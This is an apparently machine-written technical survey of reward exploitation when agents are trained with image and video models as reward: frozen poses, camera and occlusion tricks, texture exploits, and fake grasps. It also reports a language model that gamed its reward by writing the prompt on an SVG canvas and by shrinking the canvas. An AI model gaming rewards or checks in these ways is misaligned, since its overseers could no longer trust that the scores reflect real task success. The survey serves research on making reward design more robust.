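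The body has to be able to hold the pose, though. A four-legged dog can stand still in most phases of its stride, but a humanoid on one foot tips over. That may be why the ViCLIP dog froze and the ViCLIP humanoid kept stepping, but this is a guess.

Video input alone does not prevent motionless poses, since the dog froze even though ViCLIP received eight frames. In principle a video reward can distinguish a frozen dog from a walking one. But if the eight frames were consecutive, they covered well under a second of simulated time, in which a slow walk changes the picture very little. The inequality also still applies with clips in place of frames, so the agent does best by repeating whichever clip scores highest. If the model gives little weight to movement, a motionless clip is the easiest one to repeat.

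Video-TADPoLe scores each frame once in every window of consecutive frames that contains it, then averages the scores. With a window of four, it scores the same frame as the first, second, third and last frame of a clip. Luo and colleagues tried windows of one, two, four and eight frames and used four for the dog. With windows of eight or more, returns were consistently lower. The agents learned a coherent motion and repeated it, but the pose fitted the text less well.

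A likely reason is that the video model can copy from neighbouring frames, so it relies less on the prompt when it has more of them. Nobody has tested this. In the group's 2025 follow-up, however, Luo and colleagues used a window of eight for both bodies and got better walking from one of their adapted models. The follow-up's figures for the unadapted model, 145.8 and 60.2, are so close to the earlier ones that they probably come from the same runs, so the two papers don't provide a clean comparison of window lengths.

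### When the noun outweighs the verb

Luo and colleagues warn of a second reason an agent might not move. They write that it is hard to control how much each word of the prompt contributes to the reward, and that for certain prompts the agent could remain stationary because the reward may reflect the noun more than the details of the goal. They present this as a possibility and show no run in which it happened.

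The prediction needs one more condition than they state. By the chain rule of probability, the implicit classifier splits into a noun part and a verb part:

$$\log p(\text{dog walking}\mid x) = \log p(\text{dog}\mid x) + \log p(\text{walking}\mid \text{dog}, x)$$

If every pose showed a dog equally clearly, the noun part would be the same for all of them, and even a small difference in the verb part would determine which pose the agent prefers. The noun part can make the agent prefer the wrong pose only when it varies between poses. Suppose a dog standing side-on has a noun part of −0.2 and a verb part of −1.2, while a walking dog, its legs overlapping in the picture, has a noun part of −0.9 and a verb part of −0.7. Walking fits the verb better, but standing has the higher total, −1.4 against −1.6, so standing still is a true exploit in this case.

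A small verb part can also do damage without any exploit, because the noise in TADPoLe's reward may hide it for much of training.

Results from 2025 fit the idea that much of the reward comes from recognising the body. Luo and colleagues used DreamBooth, a method that ties a rare word to a particular subject, to finetune the image part of their video generator on 20 still pictures of each body. They did not change the motion part, so the generator learned nothing new about walking. Yet the humanoid's walking return rose from 145.8 to 174.7 and the dog's from 60.2 to 117.9. Training on the dog's appearance apparently made the reward a better guide to its movement. The dog's gain is large, but with a standard deviation of 49.7 over five runs, some of it could be luck.

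Finetuning the motion part on 20 demonstrations did not help walking. The humanoid's return fell to 111.5 and the dog's to 44.6, with a spread nearly as large as the averages. But the same adapted model could train a dog to jump, which was not among the demonstrations.

TADPoLe's reward also appears to respond to more than the noun in the prompt. Luo and colleagues obtained two visibly different postures from the same body when one prompt asked for a standing person with raised hands and another for one with hands on hips. In training on the hands-on-hips prompt, the humanoid was standing after 1.5 million steps but had put its hands on its hips only by 2 million. Someone who stopped the run at 1.5 million steps would have seen a motionless person with idle arms and might have concluded that the reward responded only to the noun, when the agent had not finished learning.

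### Walking in the opposite direction

Video-TADPoLe sometimes trains a humanoid to walk in the wrong direction, a failure that its hand-written scores don't make clear. With the prompts "a person walking to the right" and "a person walking to the left", the humanoid reliably learned to walk, but it went the stated way in some training runs and the opposite way in others that differed only in their random seed.

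The trouble with "left" and "right" probably arises because the model's noise predictions hardly depend on those words. The prompt's wording may contribute, because "to the left" can mean the left of the picture or the walker's own left. The single-frame problem can't be the cause, since consecutive frames show which way a body moves.

Exploration failure is another possible explanation. An agent that happens to take its first successful steps to the left will earn more by improving that gait than by starting again in the other direction, even if a walk to the right would eventually score higher. A simple way to separate the two explanations would be to flip a recorded walk horizontally and score it again with the same prompt. The background is only grass and sky, so little else in the picture would change. If the score stays the same, the reward does not distinguish walking left from walking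 right.

The shortfall in the ordinary walking scores is harder to classify. Luo and colleagues point out that the hand-written reward can contain speed thresholds that aren't in the prompt, so a slow walk may match the prompt and still lose points. In their training curves for the humanoid, the generative and hand-written rewards rise together. That counts against the simplest kind of exploit, in which the generative reward rises while performance on the real task gets worse. A weaker exploit could still begin near the top of the curve, where the humanoid's score stops at about half the reference score.

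### Newer video generators

Video-TADPoLe's generator, AnimateDiff, is old by now, and newer generators may not have this problem. Published reports of pose failures with newer generators are scarce, but mainly because few groups have used one as the only source of reward.

Wang and colleagues used CogVideoX, a later video model, but their total reward includes the simulator's own task reward. An agent that froze in a good-looking pose would lose the task reward, so their good results are little evidence of whether the video reward alone would have allowed freezing. In their comparison, a robot arm trained with another generative reward behaved oddly, picking up a puck and then moving it away from the target. That reward, Diffusion Reward, uses a video diffusion model trained on expert recordings. Wang and colleagues show this behaviour in a single illustrated episode and don't report how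 Diffusion Reward would have scored a correct delivery.

The preference for stillness has also turned up in the training of generators. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a tendency of text-to-video models to produce static, image-like clips, and argues that rewards that give a whole video one score fail to penalise this effectively. It instead cuts the video into slices and has a separate vision-language model answer questions about whether the described action takes place, with a further check for motion. The learner here is a generator rather than an agent with a body, but the incentive resembles the frozen dog's. This is a concern for frozen generative rewards, because a generator that readily produces a still clip for a prompt with a verb in it may also give a still agent an acceptable score, though no one seems to have measured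 this.

A related problem arises with text-to-motion models, which generate the movements of a human figure from a sentence. Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) write in *EasyTune* that reward models made for motion are rare, so researchers tend to use general models that match text with motion, and these may capture people's preferences about movement poorly. They add that researchers in this field usually put fitting the text ahead of physical realism. An awkward movement that matches the text could therefore score well, though they don't report an example.

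### Arm positions that CLIP may not distinguish

The most careful record of failures on still poses comes from work using CLIP as the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues trained four humanoids per prompt, kept the one with the highest CLIP reward, and recorded 100 episodes of 100 steps each. They counted an episode as a success if the humanoid was in the right pose for at least half of the steps.

| Pose | Success rate | What the rater required |
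|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% | both knees on the floor |
| Lotus position | 100% | knees on the floor facing outwards, feet inwards |
| Standing up | 100% | no falling |
| Arms raised | 100% | standing, both arms up |
| Splits | 100% | side splits, legs stretched on the floor |
| Hands on hips | 64% | hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest |
| Arms crossed | 0% | arms really crossed, not just hands touching |
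| Standing on one leg | 0% | one foot on the floor, in balance |

Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the failures with the arms to CLIP's limited capability. A humanoid with crossed arms looks much like one that is standing normally, and they conjecture that current CLIP models can't detect such small differences. They suspect that standing on one leg failed because of the humanoid's body, whose rounded feet may make the pose very hard or even impossible. That failure would then come from physics or exploration rather than from the reward model.

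Moving to the largest CLIP model raised the success rate for kneeling from 0% to 100%, which supports the view that the limit lies in CLIP. A still better model might well handle crossed arms. More work on the prompts and training settings brought no major improvement, which also suggests that CLIP is the limit. The second-prompt filter from the MountainCar experiment, used here with the prompt "a humanoid robot", didn't help with the three difficult poses, and strong filtering made them worse. It is therefore unlikely that the failures arise only because CLIP gives the noun too much weight.

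But a model's limited capability doesn't rule out exploitation. A model that measures arm positions badly will score some wrong positions too high, and training favours high scores. The humanoid that never crossed its arms had the highest CLIP reward of four runs. Whether this was an exploit or a blind spot depends on the score that properly crossed arms would have received. Rocamonde and colleagues compared the scores of correct and incorrect poses for kneeling but not for crossed arms, and they leave robustness against optimisation pressure to future work.

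The success rates also depend on the rater and the scoring rule. The only rater was one of the paper's authors. When Luo and colleagues used their own version of the CLIP method to train an agent to kneel, with a different body and learning algorithm, only 48% of outside viewers thought the result fitted the prompt. The figure for TADPoLe's humanoid was 64%, but it ended up on one knee, which would have counted as a failure under the rule in the table.

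### What the viewers preferred

The outside viewers were 25 paid, untrained participants recruited online. Luo and colleagues showed them one video from the end of each selected training run, without picking the best moment, and asked whether it fitted the prompt. They then showed videos from a diffusion-trained and a CLIP-trained agent and asked which looked more natural. For prompts with the video version, the CLIP-trained agent came from ViCLIP-RM.

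| Prompt and version of TADPoLe | Found the diffusion-trained agent more natural | Said it fitted: diffusion | Said it fitted: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog standing, image | 87.5% | 84% | 16% |
| Person kneeling, image | 70.8% | 64% | 48% |
| Lotus position, image | 62.5% | 60% | 52% |
| Splits, image | 62.5% | 84% | 64% |
| Person walking, image | 83.3% | – | – |
| Dog walking, image | 91.7% | – | – |
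| Person walking, video | 84.0% | – | – |
| Dog walking, video | 76.0% | – | – |

The diffusion-trained agent won every comparison, but not always by a convincing margin. A share of 62.5% is impossible with 25 people but matches 15 out of 24. If the viewers had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time, so the results for the lotus position and the splits are compatible with no preference. The other margins are more convincing, especially the two for the dog with the image version.

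A choice between two videos shows only which one viewers find more natural, so more viewers would have made the percentages more precise without showing that the winner looks natural. Most viewers would choose a pose they rated 2 out of 10 over one they rated 1, just as they would choose a 9 over an 8. The opponents in the video comparisons were weak, since they were the sideways walker and the dog that didn't move. Even so, 24% of viewers found ViCLIP-RM's motionless dog more natural than Video-TADPoLe's supposedly walking one.

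The answers about naturalness may also partly reflect fit. The standing dog had both the largest gap in fit and the strongest preference among the four poses. Someone who has just decided that one of two dogs isn't really standing is likely to call the other more natural, whatever its posture. The most one-sided result in the table, 91.7% for the walking dog, came from the image version, whose reward contains no information about movement, so it probably doesn't reflect what the generator had learned about how dogs move.

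A better test would compare the same videos with movement that people accept as normal, such as recordings of humans and animals, or ask viewers to rate them on a fixed scale. Luo and colleagues had a partial reference, because they also asked viewers whether the agents trained on the hand-written walking rewards matched their prompts. They do not report whether those agents looked more or less natural than their own.

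## Tricks that depend on where the camera stands

TADPoLe's reward for a step depends on one rendering from one camera. The policy reads the state of the body directly, so it can act on information that the rendering doesn't contain. Rocamonde and colleagues write $\psi$ for the function that turns a state into an image. In that notation, any reward computed from the image alone has the form

$$R(s) = g(\psi(s))$$

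and two states with the same image get the same reward. (In TADPoLe they get the same reward on average, because the noise differs.) A better generator improves $g$, but it can't restore what the image leaves out.

States that differ only in depth produce nearly identical images. Suppose a gripper 4 cm wide is closing on a puck one metre from the camera. An object's width in the picture is its real width times the camera's focal length, divided by its distance, so with a focal length of 500 pixels the gripper is 20 pixels wide. Hovering 10 cm in front of the puck, towards the camera, makes it 22 pixels wide, while missing by 10 cm to the side shifts it 50 pixels. Shadows may provide further depth clues, but TADPoLe compresses the picture and adds noise, so a two-pixel difference is easy to lose.

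If hovering and grasping earn the same reward per step, the reward doesn't distinguish between them, and an agent can exploit this over a whole episode because hovering is easier. As an invented example, suppose each step earns 0.3 until the hand appears to hold the puck and 0.6 afterwards, and the hand needs 20 steps to hover but 120 to grasp. Over 300 steps, hovering earns 174 and grasping earns 144. When states look alike, any reward given at every step favours the one the agent can reach sooner.

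### Hiding, lining up, turning and approaching

A humanoid that can't cross its arms could turn its back to the camera and hold them in front of its chest. How an ideal generator would score this follows from averaging over the states that might lie behind the picture:

$$p(y\mid x) = \int p(y\mid s)\, p(s\mid x)\, ds$$

Here $p(s\mid x)$ reflects what is usually true in training photographs that look like $x$. Suppose the probability of "arms crossed" is 0.02 when the arms visibly hang down, 0.3 when the figure is seen from behind and 0.95 when the arms are visibly crossed. Hiding the arms then scores higher than visibly failing but lower than the correct pose, so the trick would mainly be used by an agent that hasn't yet found the correct pose.

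That holds for a reward that increases with $p(y\mid x)$, but TADPoLe's alignment term measures a slope. In the earlier example with the logistic curve, it was proportional to $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.49 for the hidden arms and 0.0025 for the crossed ones. The alignment term could therefore be higher for the back view than for a correct pose, although the added noise narrows the gap.

An agent can exploit the same average by placing its hand in front of or behind an object, as seen from the camera. When a photograph shows a hand overlapping a cup, the hand is usually holding the cup, so a good model of photographs gives the picture a high score. But training searches for high-scoring states, and it can find the unusual ones in which the hand overlaps the cup without touching it. A prompt with a visible result, such as "lifting a cup", is harder to satisfy this way because the cup has to rise.

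Work with a contrastive reward gives some evidence that an agent can score higher by turning its recognisable side towards the camera. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from TADPoLe's) used ViCLIP to score simulated humanoids from four sides. It reports that frontal views often score higher because more of the body is visible, regardless of how well the humanoid moves, but doesn't say by how much. A humanoid could therefore raise its score by facing the camera and stepping sideways. The sideways walker that ViCLIP-RM produced may have done this, but that is only a guess without scores for the same walk from another angle.

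An agent could raise TADPoLe's reward by moving closer to a fixed camera, without changing its pose. The alignment term is almost certainly a mean over the whole grid, so if the two noise predictions differ mostly where the body is, the term grows with the share of the frame the body covers. Halving the distance to the camera roughly quadruples that share. An alignment term of 0.0003 would then become 0.0012, and its contribution to the reward would rise from 0.47 to 1.22. This assumes that the difference per covered cell stays the same, which nobody has checked. CLIP's cosine similarity has no built-in dependence on area, though it may still vary with the body's size in the frame.

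An agent with a first-person camera can change what the camera sees without changing the scene. Given the prompt "an open drawer", it could turn its head towards a drawer that was already open. That takes a few steps, whereas finding the handle and pulling may take hundreds. A fixed outside camera removes this option, since looking at the drawer doesn't change the picture that the model scores.

No published work appears to report a camera exploit with a frozen generative reward. Luo and colleagues report none with TADPoLe, but they don't describe any test designed to find one. The best-known camera trick comes from an experiment in which people judged the behaviour.

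### The robot that only appeared to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had non-experts compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. A neural network, which DeepMind (2017) calls the "reward predictor", learned from these comparisons, and the agent trained on the network's output.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the original account of this failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp items placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward came from a predictor trained on human judgments, not from an image generator or CLIP.

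In one respect, the human judges make the example more relevant to generative rewards. People know far more about grasping than Stable Diffusion does, and the trick still fooled them, which suggests that the clips lacked the information needed to recognize a real grasp. The method of comparison may also have contributed, since a judge who sees a hand in front of an object in one clip and far away from it in the other may reasonably prefer the first. Enough such choices would teach the predictor to reward the illusion. The example shows that training can find such a state, but not how likely this is, because OpenAI doesn't say how often the trick occurred.

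OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the judges to estimate. In the notation above, this changed $\psi$ but not the judges. It's unclear whether the lines would help a frozen generator. They could help only if its noise predictions depended on the perspective that the lines indicate, and they would also make the rendering look less like a photograph. Human judges who notice a trick can also correct the reward through their later choices, whereas a frozen generator will keep rewarding the trick until a researcher watches the videos and changes the set-up.

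### Faces on several sides

DreamFusion and its successors score a 3D object from many camera positions, but they often produce animals with a face on more than one side. Researchers call this the Janus problem. The survey *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024) gives the example of a dog with several frontal faces.

The cause lies in how these systems combine the views. They score each view separately and add up the results:

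$$\text{total}(\theta) = \sum_v \text{score}\big(\text{render}(\theta, v)\big)$$

where $\theta$ describes the object and $v$ is the camera position. If a picture of a face scores higher than a picture of the back of a head, the object with the highest total has a face in every direction. No term compares one view with another.

To prevent this, DreamFusion adds words such as "front view" or "back view" to the prompt, depending on the camera angle. This helps only partly because, according to *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023), image generators don't follow such words reliably. A generator prompted for the back view of a peacock may produce the front, which is more common in its training pictures.

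*Dream-in-Style* (2024) attributes the extra faces to using a model that handles one view at a time, and reduces them with MVDream, which generates several views of an object together. However, *A Survey On Text-to-3D Contents Generation In The Wild* (2024) considers such multi-view models far behind ordinary image generators in quality and diversity, partly because there is little 3D training data. *RecDreamer* (2025) notes that complex descriptions can still cause problems, and *ConsDreamer* (2025) still attributes a bias towards front and side views to the underlying image model.

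An agent's reward may also favor frontal views, but the agent can't grow a second face. Suppose a humanoid scores 0.5 from the front, 0.4 from either side and 0.3 from behind. With a single camera behind it, the humanoid can gain 0.2 by turning round. With four evenly spaced cameras, its average score is 0.4 whichever camera it faces. Averaging over views removes much of the incentive to turn, even though the same approach failed to prevent extra faces on 3D objects. The agent also doesn't need a generator like MVDream to keep the views consistent, because the simulator renders them all from the same body.

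### A new camera for the kneeling humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues tested how much the scene and the camera matter to a CLIP reward, using the prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling". The simulator's original camera moved with the humanoid, which they say could make some tasks "impossible to evaluate". They replaced it with a camera in a fixed position, pointing at the humanoid from slightly above. They also gave the humanoid and the background more realistic colours, because realistic textures had helped in MountainCar.

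| Textures | Camera | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 36% |
| new | original | 91% |
| new | new | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the textures. Rocamonde and colleagues call the texture change crucial and the camera change less critical for this task. They list no result for the new camera with the original textures, so the camera may have a larger or smaller effect when the scene looks artificial. The increase from 91% to 100% is also small enough to reflect variation between training runs.

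The ablation shows that success depends on the view, but not that the less successful agents were exploiting the camera. They may have earned low rewards throughout, because CLIP's scores gave them little guidance. Rocamonde and colleagues don't report how a proper kneel would have scored from the original camera.

The new camera is fixed, which may also be a drawback because the agent can move closer to it or leave the frame. A camera that follows the body at a constant distance keeps it about the same size in the picture.

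### What more cameras rule out

A second camera at a right angle to the first would expose the hovering gripper. The 10 cm gap between the gripper and the puck makes the gripper look two pixels wider in the first camera's image, but it would separate them by about 50 pixels in the second's. A second camera on the opposite side would help much less, because it would look along the same line as the first.

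The clearest evidence comes from Luo, Zhang and colleagues. They trained humanoids on simulated HumanoidBench tasks, using a reward that combined the hand-written task reward and a ViCLIP signal. They compared four fixed cameras with a camera chosen at random for each rendered episode. The last column shows results for the same learning algorithm without the visual reward.

| Task | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Random camera | No visual reward |
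|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 | 577 |
| Running | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 | 648 |
| Walking on slopes | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 | 515 |
| Sitting on a movable chair | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 | 512 |

The results on the chair task fit the camera geometry well. The two side cameras, at 90° and 270°, averaged 691, while the other two averaged 490, slightly below the result without any visual reward. Luo, Zhang and colleagues explain that the distance between the robot and the chair is easier to judge from the side. Each figure comes from only three runs and the spread is large, often more than 100 points, so the pattern is tentative.

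They also report that going from one view to four raised scores by 98 points out of 1,000 for running, 96 for slopes and 98 for sitting. Those gains equal the differences between the random camera and the 90° camera in the table. Compared with the best single camera for each task, the random camera scored 77 points higher on slopes and 33 higher on sitting, but 126 lower on running. Its main advantage may be that nobody has to know the best angle in advance.

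These agents had less to gain from exploiting the camera than a TADPoLe agent would, because the hand-written reward still counted and the visual signal faded as the behaviour approached the best clips so far. On the chair task, the visual signal also helped correct the hand-written reward, which was high whenever the robot was close to the chair, including when it sat on the chair's leg or perched on the edge. The visual signal lowered the scores of such poses.

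### How to combine the views

TeViR uses three cameras for its simulated robot-arm tasks, with one on the left, one above and one close to the object. A video model generates the target images for all three views together. TeViR then compares each camera's image with its target and takes a weighted average of the similarities. In a test on two tasks, the close view alone gave too little guidance, but leaving it out made training unstable.

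Chen and colleagues choose the weights separately for each task. For closing a window, the top view has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2 each, which gives the top view two thirds of the total weight. For opening a drawer, the close view has half. These choices add human knowledge of the task to the reward, beyond the expert videos that TeViR's video model needs. With such weights, a trick that works from the most heavily weighted camera can still earn most of the reward.

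Even with equal weights, averaging scores across cameras may reward a false grasp more than a near miss. Suppose a false grasp scores 0.8 from the front and 0.2 from the side, a near miss scores 0.4 from both, and a real grasp scores 0.8 and 0.7. The averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.75, so an agent that hasn't found the real grasp would score higher with the false grasp than with the near miss. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, which puts the false grasp last. But if the robot's forearm blocked the side view during a real grasp and cut that score to 0.1, the lowest-score rule would rank the real grasp below the false one.

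Some things are hidden from every camera. Images don't directly show how firmly a hand is gripping, and a closed hand can hide its contents from all sides. Extra views also can't make up for a model's inability to distinguish two poses. If CLIP can't tell crossed arms from hanging ones in a clear frontal view, three more angles may not help.

The reward must also receive the extra images. *Multi-View Dreaming* (2022) gives the policy two views of a pendulum, from above and from the side, because one camera provides only limited information. *UniviewVLA* (2026) includes six robot tasks in which the default camera hides details that matter for the action. Both papers address the information available to the policy. A policy with perfect depth information would still earn a reward for a false grasp if the reward were computed from one bad angle. Tasks like those in *UniviewVLA* could, however,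 make good tests for generative rewards, since they are designed to hide the information that matters.

### The cost of extra views

Luo and colleagues suggest using several camera views at once in future work on TADPoLe, since simulators can usually render a scene from any angle. Each added view needs its own rendering, compression and pair of noise predictions. Using four cameras would increase the noise predictions for a humanoid's two million steps from about four million to sixteen million.

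Choosing one camera at random at each step would give the same expected reward as averaging over all cameras, while using only as much compute as a single camera. But it would make TADPoLe's already noisy reward noisier.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation further by rendering only one episode in nine, from one camera. A small network learns from pairs of clips which body states go with higher ViCLIP scores, then supplies the visual reward at every step without a new rendering. Because the network receives the state but not the camera angle, much of the advantage of an angle that raises the score averages out over training. They report that this method takes no longer than a single-camera version. For TADPoLe, the same approach would replace most calls to Stable Diffusion with calls to a much smaller network, but the agent could then exploit that network's errors as well as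 the generator's.

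## Textures, backgrounds and written words that raise the score

An agent might also raise its reward by filling the picture with scenery that matches the prompt. Suppose a household robot with a camera on its head gets the prompt "watering the plants". It could fetch the can and pour, or walk towards a plant until leaves fill the frame. The close-up has the colours and leafy pattern of many photographs captioned with those words, though no water is flowing.

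*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (Zhao and Simoncelli, 2026) defines a visual texture as a homogeneous region of repeated elements, such as a field of grass or the bark of a tree. Its network reduces a texture to 512 numbers and generates new patches from them that closely resemble the original. The numbers are averages over the whole patch, so they describe what the grass looks like but not where each blade is. A *texture exploit*, then, is a state that scores higher than the intended behaviour even though its rendering has only the colours and patterns that usually go with the prompt, without the object or action.

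### What the agent must control

An agent can exploit texture only if the prompt is associated with a particular one. Leaves go with "watering the plants" and sand goes with "raking the beach", but no pattern fits "a person kneeling" better than it fits a person standing.

The agent must also be able to spread that texture over much of the frame. In TADPoLe's alignment term, a pattern probably counts in proportion to the area it covers, just as a body does. In an invented example, the squared difference between the two noise predictions starts at zero, and the pattern adds 0.0005 to it in every cell the pattern covers. Covering a tenth of the frame then adds about 0.1 (ln 1.1) to the reward, and covering all of it adds about 0.7 (ln 2).

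The pattern then has to survive compression and noise, which obscure faint patterns but leave large areas of colour visible. Finally, the reward model has to give the texture a high score even when the object is missing.

TADPoLe's humanoid has little control over the textures and background in its picture. The grass and sky stay the same whatever it does, its skin has a fixed colour, and walking up to a fixed camera would only fill the frame with its own body. A robot arm at a table can change a small part of the picture by moving a puck or a drawer. An agent with a first-person camera, a pen or a box of coloured blocks has more control, and a program that composes the whole picture has the most.

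### How strongly scenery affects a CLIP reward

Scenery can strongly affect the reward even when the agent can't change it. The CLIP reward for MountainCar was poorly shaped, and training failed, until Rocamonde and colleagues gave the mountain and the car realistic textures. Training then reached a 100% success rate for most settings of their second-prompt filter.

The filter works on CLIP's encodings, scaled to length 1. Write $s$ for the encoding of the image, $g$ for that of the goal prompt and $b$ for that of the prompt describing the neutral scene:

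$$R = 1 - \tfrac12\,\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big\|^2$$

Here $L$ is the line through $b$ and $g$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the image encoding the filter discards. At $\alpha=0$ the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity, and at $\alpha=1$ only the position along the line counts. Rocamonde and colleagues applied the filter to both versions of the graphics, so the filter alone can't explain the success.

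A CLIP reward can work with plain graphics. In CartPole, another toy problem, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The reward was highest for the balanced pole at every filter setting, and training succeeded without added textures.

The MountainCar result is not an exploit, because the researchers chose the scenery and their choice made the reward more useful. New textures also accounted for most of the kneeling humanoid's improvement. But when a reward depends this much on scenery, an agent that can choose its scenery could use that choice to raise its reward. For example, a robot that roams a simulated house might score higher for the same gesture in whichever room looks most like a photograph. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

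### A language model that drew its own prompt

The clearest exploit through a renderer comes from vector graphics rather than robotics. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write SVG, a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. To generate SVG from captions, they used Qwen3-8B, a language model that can't take images as input. The model writes the code, a standard program renders it, and a reward model scores how well the picture matches the caption.

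The language model learned to use SVG's text element to write the exact prompt on the canvas, which raised the similarity scores, especially those based on CLIP. Rodriguez and colleagues describe this as common but don't report how often it happened or how much it raised the reward.

Like a TADPoLe agent, the language model couldn't edit pixels or use the reward model's gradients. It wrote code instead of choosing joint movements, and a renderer turned that code into an image. The important difference is that SVG can print any sentence with a single command, while a simulated body has to obey physics.

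Two features of the set-up probably encouraged the shortcut. First, CLIP gave weak guidance on drawings that depicted the object without naming it, which Rodriguez and colleagues attribute to how little abstract shapes resemble the photographs CLIP was trained on. If a better drawing of a dog hardly raises the score, printing "a dog" may be the easiest way left to raise it. Second, they trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

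The same project produced another renderer exploit, with a reward that compared pixels. The model had to reproduce a given image, and it declared a canvas of one unit by one unit. The renderer then produced a tiny picture, and the program shrank the target to match. At that size most of the detail was gone, so the two looked alike. Rodriguez and colleagues stopped this by taking the rendering size from the target image.

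To stop the printed prompts, they stripped text elements from the code before rendering and added a large vision-language model as a second judge. Neither measure is fully effective. The code can still draw letters out of lines, and an older system shows that CLIP can encourage this. *CLIPDraw* (2021) adjusts pen strokes to make a drawing match a prompt, and it tends to write words. For the prompt "Third Eye", it scattered shapes resembling "third" and "eye" over the image. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) shows the same tendency in a system that optimises whole images against CLIP, which produced pictures containing the words "peas", "corn" and "flower".

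Written words can also mislead vision-language judges. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an image generator was trained to draw a given number of animals, with a reward based on the vision-language model LLaVA. It learned to write text resembling the number instead, and one picture shows "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The larger, newer judge that Rodriguez and colleagues use may be less vulnerable to this, but they don't report testing it separately.

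The MountainCar filter probably wouldn't help, because it keeps the direction in which the goal prompt differs from the neutral one, and a printed goal prompt is likely to move the image encoding in that direction.

### Would a diffusion reward pay for the words?

*Dyslexify* (2025) traces CLIP's weakness to its reliance on text supervision. Internet captions often repeat words visible in the picture, as with book covers and shop signs, so reading those words helps CLIP match images to captions. *Less is More* (2023) notes that CLIP fails when the words in an image contradict its content, and builds a test by printing the name of an easily confused category on each photograph.

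Stable Diffusion also learned from captioned internet pictures, so its implicit classifier could have the same weakness. A picture of a sign printed with "a person kneeling" is rare overall but much less rare among pictures with that caption. The reconstruction term rewards how much more common a picture is with the caption than overall, and it doesn't penalize the sign for being an odd picture.

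The alignment term might do the opposite and score half-legible lettering higher than clear print. If large letters stay readable through the noise and leave no doubt about the caption, $p(y\mid x)$ is close to 1 and its slope is small.

Written words may be less of a problem with Stable Diffusion than with CLIP. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP-type models but not its image encoder, so it doesn't necessarily inherit weaknesses in how CLIP reads images. It also compresses each patch of 8 by 8 pixels to one cell before adding noise, which makes small print unreadable. Early versions often misspell the words they generate, which suggests that their noise predictions depend only loosely on exact letters. Newer generators spell far better, so a reward built on one may be more vulnerable to prompts written in the image.

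Nobody seems to have run the experiment, although the SVG set-up would suit it well. A researcher could keep the language model and renderer and replace CLIP with TADPoLe's reward.

### Shape bias in diffusion classifiers

Tests with photographs give some idea of how much generators rely on texture. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. A diffusion model's answer was the label whose prompt gave the smallest prediction error. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. The accuracy column covers 17 sets of distorted or unusual images.

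| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| People, on average | 96% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93% | 69% |
| CLIP, one prompt per label | 80% | 55% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per label | 57% | 71% |
| ResNet-50, a standard image classifier | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with diffusion-style noise | 78% | 43% |

The two ResNet-50 rows suggest that noise causes much of the effect. Noise obscures fine patterns but leaves outlines visible, so a network that works on noisy images has to rely on the outlines. TADPoLe also adds noise, which should make its reward depend more on outlines.

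The gap between Stable Diffusion and CLIP is harder to interpret. CLIP rewards usually compare the image with a single goal prompt, so 80% is the more relevant figure, which makes the gap 13 points. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023), which introduced the classification method, warns that the models aren't directly comparable because they differ in size, image resolution and training data.

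*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that unmodified CLIP relies more on shape and less on texture than the other classifiers it tested. Finetuning made CLIP rely more on texture, especially at higher image resolution, but finetuning with a contrastive objective preserved its preference for shape. A team that finetunes CLIP for its simulator could therefore make texture exploits easier without noticing.

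A shape bias of 93% is weak evidence about the robot facing a wall of leaves. In the test pictures, a shape and a texture compete for the label, but the close-up has no competing shape, and the test doesn't measure how high a texture scores alone. The classifier also differs from TADPoLe's reward because it compares labels using the conditional error, with more weight on low noise levels, while TADPoLe compares one prompt with no prompt at a middling noise level. The result is most relevant to the reconstruction term, which contains the conditional error, and less relevant to the alignment term.

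Relying on shape also causes problems. All the generators that Jaini and colleagues tested were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated images, and a humanoid can easily end up sideways or upside down.

### Small perturbations and adaptive attacks

Other work tests whether tiny, deliberate changes to pixels can make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) describes generative classifiers as often more robust than discriminative ones, which learn only to separate labels. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense? Try Diffusion* (2024) reports that a classifier built from Stable Diffusion withstood strong attacks without any special training, including some with full access to the model's internals. Neither claim is specifically about CLIP, so it is an inference that a generative reward would be more robust than a contrastive one.

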